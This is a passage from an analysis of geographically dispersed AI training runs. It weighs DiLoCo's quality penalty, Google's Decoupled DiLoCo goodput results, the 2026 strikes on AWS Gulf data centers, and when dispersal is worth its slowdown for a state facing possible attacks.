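*LACCO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 134-million-parameter model, whose loss was about 7% higher with 16 replicas than with two. The penalty would probably be smaller for large models. Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total batch at about 2 million tokens, which left each of 64 replicas with only about 30,000, while leading developers use batches many times larger. Newer optimizers also reduce the penalty substantially. But a state planning 23 replicas, one for each site in Epoch AI's design, should not assume that its penalty would be as small as with eight.

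### Whether the penalty disappears in larger models

Charles and colleagues argue that DiLoCo catches up with data parallelism as models grow, and the gaps in their main experiments do shrink with size. They fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas:

- Data parallelism: *L* = 18.129 *N*^(−0.0953)
- Four replicas: *L* = 19.762 *N*^(−0.0992)

These curves cross at about 4 billion parameters, and the curve for eight replicas crosses the data-parallel one at about 10 billion. If the curves held, a state training a leading model at four or eight sites would lose no model quality.

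The researchers then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters with one, two and four replicas. Two replicas did slightly better than data parallelism at both sizes, but four did slightly worse. At 4 billion parameters, the loss with four replicas was 2.230, against 2.224 for data parallelism, a gap of 0.27%. At 10 billion it was 2.096 against 2.090, a gap of 0.29%. (The published table gives 0.18% for the smaller model, which does not match the losses printed beside it.) The gap at 2.4 billion was 0.26%, so it stopped shrinking between 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The researchers did not train any model larger than 2.4 billion parameters with eight replicas.

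The curves are too imprecise to predict how such small gaps will change. For data parallelism at 10 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of 2.020, but the actual loss was 3.5% higher. That error is about twelve times the 0.29% gap. Poor settings may explain part of the error, because the researchers extrapolated the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones. A different extrapolation changed the loss for a single replica at 10 billion parameters by 0.8%, so better tuning could easily widen or narrow the gap.

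If loss does fall more slowly with size in large models, closing a given gap in loss takes more computation. Between 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the data-parallel losses imply an exponent of −0.068 instead of −0.0953. Closing a 1.1% gap would then take about 1.38 times the computation, and a 0.29% gap about 1.09 times.

Other results are more encouraging. In Streaming DiLoCo's tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gap for four replicas narrowed from 2.2% after 25 billion tokens to 0.8% after 250 billion. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which tests a version whose replicas do not wait for each other, reports that eight replicas matched data parallelism on benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Benchmarks measure such gaps imprecisely, however. Charles and colleagues found one of theirs quite noisy, and models with equal scores could still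 differ by 1% in loss.

### The distance from leading models

All these comparisons involve models far smaller than a racing state would train. *Dion3* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained models with a trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as the largest model in Charles and colleagues' study.

The difference in computation is even greater. Their 10-billion-parameter runs took about 1.2 × 10²² calculations each. Epoch AI's figures from the end of 2025 imply that leading models had taken roughly 5,000 to 50,000 times as many. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would take about 4 million times as many.

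Developers have used DiLoCo and related methods in larger runs than those of Charles and colleagues. INTELLECT-1 used about five times as much computation as their largest runs, and at the end of 2025 Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model with a related method. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a concentrated model from the same period trained with similar computation, which suggests that the penalty was not severe. But the two models differ in size, data and purpose, so the comparison cannot distinguish a penalty of 1.06 from one of 1.5.

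A government could measure the penalty much more accurately before committing itself. It could train the same model twice, once with data parallelism and once with DiLoCo, using 1,000 times the computation of Charles and colleagues' largest runs. The two runs together would use about 0.05% of the computation in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run.

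## Letting sites train without waiting for each other: gains when hardware fails

DiLoCo reduces how often sites exchange results, but every site must still take part in each exchange. If one site is slow or loses a machine, the others wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a version that removes the waiting. Replicas of the model train independently, and a central synchronizer merges whatever results are available.

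In Google's simulations, a run with more than a million chips loses far less time to hardware failures when its parts train without waiting for each other than when they train synchronously, as is usual. Dispersed training could therefore be faster than concentrated training as most developers practice it now. But the gain comes from splitting the run into independent replicas, which a developer can also do on one campus.

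### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

The method divides the model into 24 fragments and merges one of them at every training step, so each fragment's turn comes once every 24 steps. A merge works as follows:

1. Each site trains its own replica on its own share of the data. After every step, it sends the synchronizer a count of the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
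2. The synchronizer waits for reports from a minimum number of replicas, called the quorum. Google usually set the quorum at one.
3. The synchronizer then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more replicas can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from every replica that has reported and averages their changes, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more tokens.
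5. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the updated fragment to all the sites. Each site has gone on training in the meantime, and replaces its own version of the fragment when the new one arrives.

The grace window costs no training time if it is short enough. Google allows two training steps for each exchange, so the spare time is

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send)

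If a step takes 20 seconds, the quorum 2 seconds and the merge 10, the synchronizer has 28 seconds to spare and can use most of them to wait for slower replicas.

The weight of a replica that has processed *t* tokens in *s* steps is

*w* = *t* × (*t*/*s*)

A replica that takes half as many steps as the others, at the normal batch size, gets half the weight. One that takes the usual number of steps with half its chips offline gets a quarter of the weight, because it processes half as many tokens in total and half as many per step.

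Google's researchers also changed how the synchronizer averages. They found that the changes from different replicas were nearly perpendicular. The average of *M* perpendicular changes of equal length is only 1/√*M* as long as each one, so with 16 replicas the model would move only a quarter as far. The new method averages lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update's size steady. With 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

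### Why one failure no longer stops the rest

In an elastic synchronous run, such as the one Google used for Gemini 2.5, a failed chip stops the whole run for tens of seconds while the system reconfigures to work without it. The run pauses again when the repaired chips return. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the replica with the failed chip pauses while the others keep training. If the paused replica misses a merge, the synchronizer gives it a weight of zero.

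After a short interruption, a replica resumes with slightly outdated weights and receives the current fragments one by one. After a longer one, it copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy replica, stores any updates that arrive during the transfer, and then applies them. The healthy replica keeps training while it sends the copy.

Google simulated the effect on goodput, assuming each chip suffers a random interruption about once a year. A failing chip temporarily takes the group of chips around it offline, and the affected cluster needs tens of seconds to regroup. The researchers call the failure rate aggressive and say they chose the numbers of chips arbitrarily.

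| Chips | Average time between failures | One run, not elastic | One elastic run | Eight replicas | 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 105 seconds | 57% | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Training that needs 100 uninterrupted days would take 172 days as one elastic run on 1.2 million chips, but 114 days with eight replicas. On 150,000 chips, it would take 114 days as one elastic run and 102 days with eight replicas.

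Goodput still falls as chips are added because each replica is a tightly coupled cluster that pauses when one of its own chips fails. With eight replicas, each cluster has an eighth of the chips and therefore an eighth of the failures, so eight replicas with 1.2 million chips in total have the same goodput, 88%, as a single elastic run with 150,000.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares its 88% goodput with the 27% for a run without elasticity. The 58% for an elastic run is a fairer baseline, since Google already trains that way.

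### Tests of model quality

Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, on 170 billion. The table gives average benchmark scores. For the last column, the researchers imposed the failures they would expect with 1.2 million chips.

| Model and benchmarks | Data parallelism, no failures | Eight replicas, no failures | Eight replicas, frequent failures |
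|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, text | 70.1 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 5 billion parameters, vision | 58.7 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| Mixture of experts, text | 68.4 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| Mixture of experts, vision | 54.9 | 55.1 | 54.3 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. Eight replicas did slightly worse in shorter training runs. In the comparison of models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, they scored lower than data parallelism on vision at every size, by 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points. More training seems to help. The 2-billion-parameter model trailed data parallelism after 26 billion tokens but was ahead on both text and vision after 1.3 trillion.

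Adding replicas improves goodput but may lower quality. Google's researchers report slightly worse results with 16 replicas than with eight, and did not test more than 16. A state with 23 sites, as in Epoch AI's design, therefore has another reason to group some of them into larger replicas.

These comparisons also rest on benchmark scores, which are too imprecise to rule out a compute-equivalent penalty of about a quarter.

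### Mixed and borrowed hardware

A state that spreads its training across many sites may have different chips at each site. Google tested this with eight replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, half on one type of chip and half on another. The slowest replica was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation.

When the synchronizer waited for all eight replicas, goodput was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most merges included only one replica. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and brought the vision score back up to 37.0. The text score was 55.3, compared with 54.4 when the synchronizer waited for all eight replicas.

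Replicas can also join partway through a run. In another test, Google began with four replicas and added others intermittently, to simulate using chips that are idle at night. Adding one replica cut training time by 10% but made a data-parallel run 7% slower, because bringing in the new chips took more time than they saved. Adding 12 cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism. A government could bring civilian data centers into a run this way when it needs more capacity.

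### When the efficiency cost is negative

If Decoupled DiLoCo has no quality penalty, the simulations imply that a dispersed run with eight replicas would finish before a single elastic run at every size tested. Dispersed training would then be more efficient than the usual way of training on one campus.

If there is a penalty, the result depends on the number of chips. Suppose the decoupled run needs *k* times the computation to reach the same quality. It finishes first only if

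*k* < (goodput of the decoupled run) / (goodput of the elastic run)

For eight replicas, the limit is 1.11 with 150,000 chips, 1.20 with 300,000, 1.36 with 600,000 and 1.52 with 1.2 million. Charles and colleagues' results for ordinary DiLoCo with eight replicas imply a penalty of about 1.26. If that penalty also applied here, the decoupled run would be slower with 300,000 chips and faster with 600,000. With 1.2 million chips, it would take 143 days instead of 172.

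The failure rate matters just as much. Salpekar and colleagues expect a rate at Meta that works out to one failure per GPU every 3.4 years, less than a third of the rate in Google's simulation. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would together fail about as often as 350,000 chips in the simulation, and a penalty of 1.26 would roughly cancel the gain.

Current runs have less lost time to recover. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google's training run for the model lost only about 7% of its time, roughly half to elastic regrouping and half to rare cases in which the elastic system failed. Recovering all of that time would have offset a penalty of only 1.07×.

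The gain would be much larger in a run the size of Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. At Meta's failure rate, the design's 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure about every 29 seconds, close to the interval for 1.2 million chips in Google's simulation. A single elastic run might then waste about 40% of its time.

These are extrapolations from small experiments. Google used about a thousand real chips and simulated the loss of others by shrinking the batch. The largest model in its quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters. Nobody has published a test of the synchronizer with hundreds of thousands of chips, where congestion or software faults could reduce the gain.

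### Why distance itself earns none of the gain

A single campus can also divide its chips into eight independent replicas and connect them through a synchronizer. The campus would have the same goodput as eight distant sites if its hardware failed as often as theirs.

Google's own long-distance test supports this. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas spread across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight replicas in one data center. Each merge took longer over the slower links, but still less than one training step, so the chips did not have to wait.

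Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived because they didn't reserve extra bandwidth, which a developer would do for a large run. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia, which lost only 4% of throughput, is a better guide to data parallelism on a well-prepared network.

A campus can also limit the damage from failures while still exchanging gradients at every step. Meta's system does this by dropping only the faulty replica. To check the effect on quality, Salpekar and colleagues trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at a time, in some tests for thousands of steps. Training fluctuated briefly, but they found no distinguishable difference in the overall results.

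Spare hardware also helps. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* describes clusters of 9,216 chips in which optical switches can connect any of 144 blocks. When 128 blocks run four jobs of about 2,000 chips each, the other 16 can replace any that fail.

These methods may not be enough for several million chips. Meta's engineers expect to halve the three-minute stall in their test, but if failures came every 29 seconds, even the shorter stall would leave almost no time for training. *SPARe* proposes keeping synchronous runs going through failures by having several groups of chips process the same data, but this doubles or triples the computation.

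The largest concentrated projects may therefore need to decouple their replicas for reliability alone. If they do, they will accept any quality penalty this brings, and a state that moves the same replicas to distant sites will incur no further quality penalty. The extra cost of distance would then come mostly from building and running more sites, since the links between them can be modest.

### Shared weaknesses that remain

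The failures in Google's simulation are random, independent and mostly temporary. An attacker would choose the targets, might hit several at once, and could destroy a site permanently. Google removed entire replicas during its tests and later brought them back, which shows that a run can continue without one. But the goodput figures do not predict how much work a project would complete after permanently losing a site.

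The synchronizer is also a target. Google divides it into as many parts as there are replicas and runs them on ordinary processors, which Google considers very stable. Each part keeps working when its replica is offline, but the parts must combine their results at every merge. The simulated failures affect only the training chips. If a strike destroyed the synchronizer, each site could continue training alone, but the replicas would diverge until the operators restored it.

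A state can reduce this risk cheaply by keeping up-to-date copies of the synchronizer at several sites, because the synchronizer stores only the model's weights and the outer optimizer's running totals and needs no AI chips. The state could also train without a synchronizer. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a method in which replicas exchange results directly with a few others at a time. A slow replica then delays only its current partners, as long as the system can skip or reschedule a failed exchange.

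Independent replicas can still spread errors. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, corrupted numbers on seven machines caused 37 interruptions, some of which took days to trace. A replica with such a fault may keep reporting normally, and the synchronizer would then merge its results with the rest.

Very late updates can also harm training. *HeLoCo* (2026) explains that when a system applies each replica's update as soon as it arrives, slow replicas send updates based on outdated weights, and the model may learn less well than with synchronous training. In *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, Shah and Sun (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model to test the type of outer optimizer found in Decoupled DiLoCo. When they delayed updates by eight rounds, the loss rose to 241, compared with about 11 for random guessing. An alternative that shrinks late updates and discards the oldest ended with a loss of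 9.9.

Those runs were too short to produce a useful model, and Shah and Sun note that delays in real runs are much smaller. Decoupled DiLoCo also leaves late replicas out of a merge and requires a recovering replica to catch up within 24 steps. A state that expects attacks on its network should keep these limits, because damaged links could cause much longer delays than ordinary faults do.

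## What dispersal saves when sites are struck

If an attack destroys three of 23 equal sites, the rest of the training run takes 15% longer. If it destroys a project's only campus, the run stops until the state finds other chips. Dispersal can therefore save months, but it saves less when one attack disables many sites or when the state can quickly replace a lost campus.

### What can survive

An attack can cost a project its computing capacity, its progress on the current model and its chance of finishing ahead of a rival.

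Training progress, meaning the model's weights and optimizer state, is the easiest to protect. In most forms of dispersed training, every site holds a copy. A single campus can get nearly the same protection by sending copies elsewhere. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, a copy would be about 1 petabyte, assuming 14 bytes per parameter. One 800-gigabit-per-second link could send that in less than three hours. If the project sent copies back to back, an attack that destroyed the campus would erase less than six hours of training.

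Dispersal does much more for computing capacity, because chips at the surviving sites can go on training.

Whether the state still finishes first depends on the length of the delay and the size of its lead. A state two months ahead would keep its lead after a two-week delay, but would fall behind after a six-month delay unless its rival slowed down too.

### How much longer the run takes

Suppose an attack destroys *k* of *n* equal sites and the others continue as one run. The remaining work then takes *n*/(*n* − *k*) times as long. If the run had *R* days left, the delay is

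delay = *R* × *k*/(*n* − *k*)

If a project with 50 days left loses three of its 23 sites, it finishes 7.5 days later. The table shows how much longer the remaining work takes for projects of different sizes.

| Sites before the attack | One destroyed | Three destroyed | Five destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 300% | Run stops |
| 10 | 11% | 43% | 100% |
| 23 | 5% | 15% | 28% |

A state that expects to lose only one site gets most of the benefit of dispersal by splitting its training across a few sites. Having many sites matters more against a rival that can destroy several.

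Real sites would differ in size. If the three lost sites drew 800 megawatts each, like the largest in Epoch AI's design, the project would lose 24% of its capacity, and the remaining work would take 32% longer instead of 15%.

Damage to the network can make the loss worse. If the fiber ring in Epoch AI's design ran through the switches at each site, destroying three sites would also break the ring in three places. If the breaks were evenly spaced, the 20 surviving sites would form separate groups of seven, seven and six. A run that continued in one group of seven would take more than three times as long as it would on all 23 sites. The state could avoid this by laying fiber that bypasses each site. It could also have the groups synchronize rarely over ordinary commercial lines until engineers repaired the ring, and accept some loss of model quality.

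### When several sites fail together

Counting sites overstates survivability if a single event can disable many of them. Suppose each of 23 sites has a 10% chance of being disabled by an attack. The project loses 2.3 sites on average, whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance of losing more than half the sites is less than one in a million. If all 23 sites rely on the same vulnerable system and fail together, the chance of losing everything is 10%, and the project is no safer than a single campus facing the same risk.

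In most projects, some but not all of the sites would share a point of failure. If six of the 23 sites drew power from the same lines, losing those lines would stop all six, and the remaining work would take 35% longer. Pipeline parallelism across sites also makes them depend on each other, so losing any one stops the run.

Dispersal helps mainly against attacks on individual sites, such as covert sabotage and conventional missile strikes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, places these between the extremes in a list of ways that China might try to stop an American AI project, and considers the milder options far more likely. Dispersal offers little protection against the attacks at either end of the list. The mildest is a cyberattack, which could exploit a flaw in software that all the sites use. The most extreme is a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, which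 would damage power grids and electronics across the country.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran's drone strikes of March 2026 showed that sites meant to back each other up can fail together. Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centers into regions, and each region has at least three "availability zones" with their own facilities. The zones in a region are physically separate but lie within 100 km of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). If a fire or power cut disables one zone, customers can continue in another.

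The drones directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon's March 2 statement, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), described two of the three UAE zones as "significantly impaired". The third was operating normally, but some of its services were affected because they depended on the other two.

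*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the standard recovery plans failed because two zones went down at once. Several large banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down. Moving to a neighboring country did not necessarily help. The software company Kong tried to move services to Bahrain on March 2 but found that critical AWS services were not responding there, according to its status log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

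A second zone failed in April and took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand.

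Amazon said most customers recovered by restoring backups or copying accessible data to other regions (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). They could use data centers outside the war, in Europe, Asia or the United States. A state that keeps all its sites on its own territory may have no safe alternative if a rival's missiles can reach the whole country.

This case shows that separating sites by up to 100 km, which may be enough to protect against accidents, is not enough to protect against an enemy that intends to hit several of them. But it is only one case, and it involved ordinary cloud services near Iran. It doesn't show how strikes would affect a training run, or how easily a rival could hit sites deep inside a large country.

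### How soon a state could replace what it lost

Rebuilding a damaged site can be slow even for a very rich owner. At the end of April, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that Amazon expected repairs in the UAE and Bahrain to take several months. In September the company was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Money was not the obstacle, since Haranas puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. The war continued, and repaired buildings could have been attacked again.

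A country can use new data centers that open elsewhere instead of rebuilding the same site. A 2026 simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI infrastructure suggests that this would greatly limit the damage.

The simulation started from forecasts of how many AI chips each country would have and how quickly algorithms would improve. Together these determine a country's "effective computation", which rises when the country adds chips or when better algorithms get more out of each chip. The simulation then removed some of a country's chips and calculated how much later that country would reach superintelligence. The main scenarios were as follows.

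| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50% to 90% of existing chips once | Little delay |
| Destroy the leading chip factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Destroy existing chips and factories together | Little increase in peak delay, but the attack remains effective for longer |
| Do both, then keep destroying 90% of new chips each month | Much longer delay |

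Destroying even 90% of a country's chips achieves little in the first scenario because the country soon adds more than it lost. For example, if capacity doubles every year, construction continues on schedule after the attack, and no chips wear out, the country more than replaces its losses within a year.

| Time after the attack | Planned capacity | Actual capacity | Time behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|
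| 0 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The last column shows how much earlier the country would have had the same capacity without the attack. It leaves out the research the country could not do while it was short of chips.

Attacks on chip factories, by contrast, cut off future supply. There are fewer than a dozen leading factories, and the author estimates that losing them would remove more than 90% of new chips for years. That loss matters most when a country has yet to build most of the computing capacity it needs. But the country may already have installed the chips by the time AI is powerful enough to alarm a rival into attacking.

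In every scenario, an attack in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by three years at most. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise questions whether sabotage can stop a state from making progress in AI.

The result depends heavily on the defender continuing to build. The author acknowledges that investors might stop paying for data centers that a rival could destroy, and the government would then have to pay. The simulation also assumes that AI will speed up its own development, which makes lost chips less important as algorithms improve. If this speedup is slower than forecast, an attack could cause a longer delay.

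The author calls these delays limited because they would not let rivals hold back superintelligence indefinitely. But a state with a lead of only a few months could lose the race if it were delayed by even one year.

### How replacement reduces the benefit of dispersal

A government can restore a damaged project much faster if it takes over chips already running elsewhere. In one version of the simulation, the government gives 90% of the country's surviving chips to the leading AI company, which uses all of them for research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on chips and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the company could have more computing capacity than it would have had without the attack.

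How much time dispersal saves therefore depends largely on how long it takes to find replacement chips. Suppose a project has 50 days of work left, and the state can replace all its lost capacity after *T* days. A concentrated project that has lost its only campus waits the full *T* days. A dispersed project that has lost *k* of *n* equal sites continues at reduced speed, and loses only *T* × *k*/*n* days if the replacements arrive before it finishes. The table compares the loss of one campus with the loss of three of 23 sites.

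| Time to replace lost capacity | Delay on one campus | Delay across 23 sites | Time saved by dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 0.9 days | 6.1 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 3.9 days | 26.1 days |
| 180 days | 180 days | 7.5 days | 172.5 days |

In the last row, the dispersed project finishes before any replacement chips arrive. The table assumes that both projects have up-to-date copies of the model and that the attack destroys the entire campus. Some buildings on a very large campus might survive, so the table may overstate the benefit of dispersal.

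A week would be very fast for a project the size of Epoch AI's design. The state would have to take replacement chips from companies using them for other work. Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity is.

Legal and security rules can also keep a state from using chips that exist. Christian notes that some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf could not lawfully move their data abroad, so they had to wait for local repairs. A government that allows its most advanced model to run only in guarded facilities would have a similar problem.

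The replacement chips would probably be spread across many sites, too. A project designed for one campus would need long-distance links and software for dispersed training to combine them. A state that prefers a single campus therefore has reason to prepare both before an attack, even if it never uses them in normal times.

### More targets and a higher political cost

Dispersal also means that a rival needs a much larger attack to cause the same delay. Delaney counts sabotage as serious if it delays a project by at least six months. Destroying one campus would be enough to do that to a concentrated project that could not find other chips for that long. If the project instead had 23 equal sites and 50 days of work left, a rival would have to destroy 18 of them, assuming that the state replaced none and the other five continued together.

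The number of targets matters politically as well as militarily. The simulation's author argues that a rival could present a small strike as a limited action and offer to negotiate, making full retaliation harder to justify. Strikes on dozens of sites across a country's mainland would look much more like the start of a war. The author expects that a serious attack on a country's AI computing would involve several dozen targets, including chip factories. Such an attack would be enormously difficult against a nuclear power. The author considers it almost infeasible for China, because China would have to destroy more sites than the United States would and is less able to strike overseas.

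Dispersal makes an attack harder and riskier for a rival only if the rival has to strike the sites openly and one by one. A cyberattack that disabled all of them through shared software would need no missiles, and the targeted state might struggle to prove who was responsible.

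## Calculating when the slowdown is worth paying

Dispersal slows every training run, but a state benefits from it only if a rival attacks. The state can compare the slowdown with the benefit by measuring both in days. Each day of delay shortens the state's lead by a day, as long as the rival keeps to its own schedule.

### Turning a penalty into days

A slowdown from synchronization is already a delay, but a compute-equivalent penalty, *f*, needs converting into days. Epoch AI notes that a developer can make up the computation by training for longer or using a larger cluster.

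Extending a run of *T* days on the same chips adds (*f* − 1) × *T* days, or 26 days to a 100-day run if the penalty is 1.26. If the state instead keeps the run at 100 days and postpones the start until it has enough extra chips, the delay depends on how fast its capacity grows. With growth by a factor *g* each year,

delay = ln *f* / ln *g* years

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, making up for a penalty of 1.26 takes 52 days. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth, which puts the wait between 47 and 61 days.

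Fivefold growth probably overstates how quickly chips accumulate, because developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that run lengths have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Without that increase, growth is about 3.6-fold a year and the wait is 66 days. The record computing capacity of a single data center has grown at a similar rate, about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

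| Penalty | Extend a 100-day run | Wait, with fivefold growth | Wait, with 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5 days | 11 days | 15 days |
| 1.26 | 26 days | 52 days | 71 days |
| 1.5 | 50 days | 92 days | 125 days |

Extending a 100-day run is quicker than waiting in every case, but waiting becomes quicker when runs are long. With fivefold growth and a penalty of 1.26, the two take equally long for a run of about 200 days.

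A very long run can also be overtaken by a project that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 and algorithms improve threefold. Together these give a factor of 4.05 a year, which makes the best run length 1/ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months. A state whose runs already last that long should not extend them to make up for a penalty.

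Waiting also works only if more chips are on the way. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so the state must have ordered the extra capacity long before. If it foresees the penalty, it could make the project 26% larger from the start. For Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, that would add about $62 billion to the $240 billion cost of buildings and servers, but it would cause no delay if enough chips and power were available.

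If a waiting state could make full use of threefold annual progress in algorithms on top of fivefold growth in computation, the wait would fall from 52 days to 31.

### The break-even strike probability

Suppose a concentrated run takes *T* days and dispersal lengthens it by a fraction *c*. The chance of a strike during the run is *p*. A strike delays the dispersed run by *d* days and the concentrated run by *D* days more than that. The expected finishing times are

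concentrated: *T* + *p*(*d* + *D*)

dispersed: *T* + *cT* + *pd*

The dispersed run finishes sooner on average if *pD* is greater than *cT*, which means

*p* > *cT*/*D*

The right-hand side is the break-even strike probability. A farmer can use the same rule for frost, protecting a crop only when the chance of frost is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

The table applies the formula to a 100-day run. The 5% slowdown is Epoch AI's upper limit for synchronizing at every step over dedicated fiber. The 26% slowdown is the penalty for eight replicas that synchronize rarely, and the 50% is Epoch AI's higher estimate from the same experiments.

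| Extra delay from a strike on one campus (*D*) | 5% slowdown | 26% slowdown | 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days | 19% | Almost 100% | Never pays |
| 60 days | 8.3% | 43% | 83% |
| 173 days | 2.9% | 15% | 29% |
| 365 days | 1.4% | 7.1% | 13.7% |
| 767 days | 0.7% | 3.4% | 6.5% |

The rows for 26 and 173 days match the earlier comparison between losing one campus and losing three of 23 sites, if the state needs 30 or 180 days to replace its chips. The last row is for a state that can find no other chips, and uses Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 years to build a gigawatt-scale data center.

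The time needed to replace a campus matters as much as the slowdown. Increasing the slowdown from 5% to 26% raises the break-even probability about fivefold, and cutting *D* from a year to 60 days raises it sixfold. A state that could replace its campus within a month would have almost no reason to accept a 26% slowdown, even if it were sure of an attack.

The most relevant published probabilities are Delaney's personal estimates for a race led by the United States. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. Together these imply a 42% chance of serious attacks. (Delaney's overall figure of about 25% also requires the United States to back down, but an attack costs time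 whether or not it does.)

These estimates cover the whole race, not a single run. If the race consisted of ten runs with equal and independent risks, a total risk of 42% would mean about 5% per run. With a *D* of 173 days, that would justify a 5% slowdown but not a 26% one.

The estimates also include cyberattacks, which dispersal does little to prevent. If cyberattacks made up half of the total, the chance of a physical attack would be about 2.3% per run, too low to justify even the 5% slowdown. But a rival would have the most reason to attack a run that it expected to be decisive. If the entire 42% were the chance of a physical attack on one run, a 26% slowdown would be worthwhile whenever *D* was more than 62 days.

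### When the layouts face different risks

The formula assumes that a strike is equally likely whichever layout the state chooses. In practice, a rival might attack a dispersed project less often because each strike achieves less, or more often because some sites have weaker defenses. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat the risk of preventive war as the result of several variables. With separate probabilities, dispersal pays if

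*cT* < *p*₁*D*₁ − *p*₂*D*₂

where *p*₁ and *D*₁ are the chance of a strike and the total delay it causes for the concentrated run, and *p*₂ and *D*₂ are the same quantities for the dispersed run.

Suppose a campus faces a 10% chance of a strike that would delay it by 180 days. Its expected delay is 18 days. The table shows the expected delay for a dispersed run in four cases. In the first three, a strike destroys three of 23 equal sites halfway through the run.

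| Dispersed run | Slowdown | Chance of a strike | Delay from a strike | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk as the campus | 5 days | 10% | 8 days | 5.8 days |
| Three times the risk | 5 days | 30% | 8 days | 7.4 days |
| Same risk, slower method | 26 days | 10% | 9 days | 26.9 days |
| One attack stops every site | 5 days | 10% | 180 days | 23 days |

Tripling the chance of a strike adds less than two days, because each strike does so little damage. For the same reason, deterring every strike would save less than a day in the first case. Nearly all the benefit comes from making each strike less damaging, and that benefit disappears if one attack can stop every site.

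### Minimizing delay and staying ahead

A state in a race may care more about finishing first than about its average delay. Suppose a state is 10 days ahead and faces a 20% chance of a strike that would stop its single campus for 180 days. Dispersal at a 26% slowdown would cut its expected delay from 36 days to about 28. But the slowdown would certainly put the state 16 days behind, while keeping the single campus would give it an 80% chance of staying ahead.

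The next table shows where the state would finish relative to its rival, using the same strike delays as before and assuming the rival keeps to its schedule.

| Initial lead | Layout | No strike | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | One campus | 10 days ahead | 170 days behind |
| 10 days | Dispersed, 5% slowdown | 5 days ahead | 3 days behind |
| 10 days | Dispersed, 26% slowdown | 16 days behind | 25 days behind |
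| 90 days | One campus | 90 days ahead | 90 days behind |
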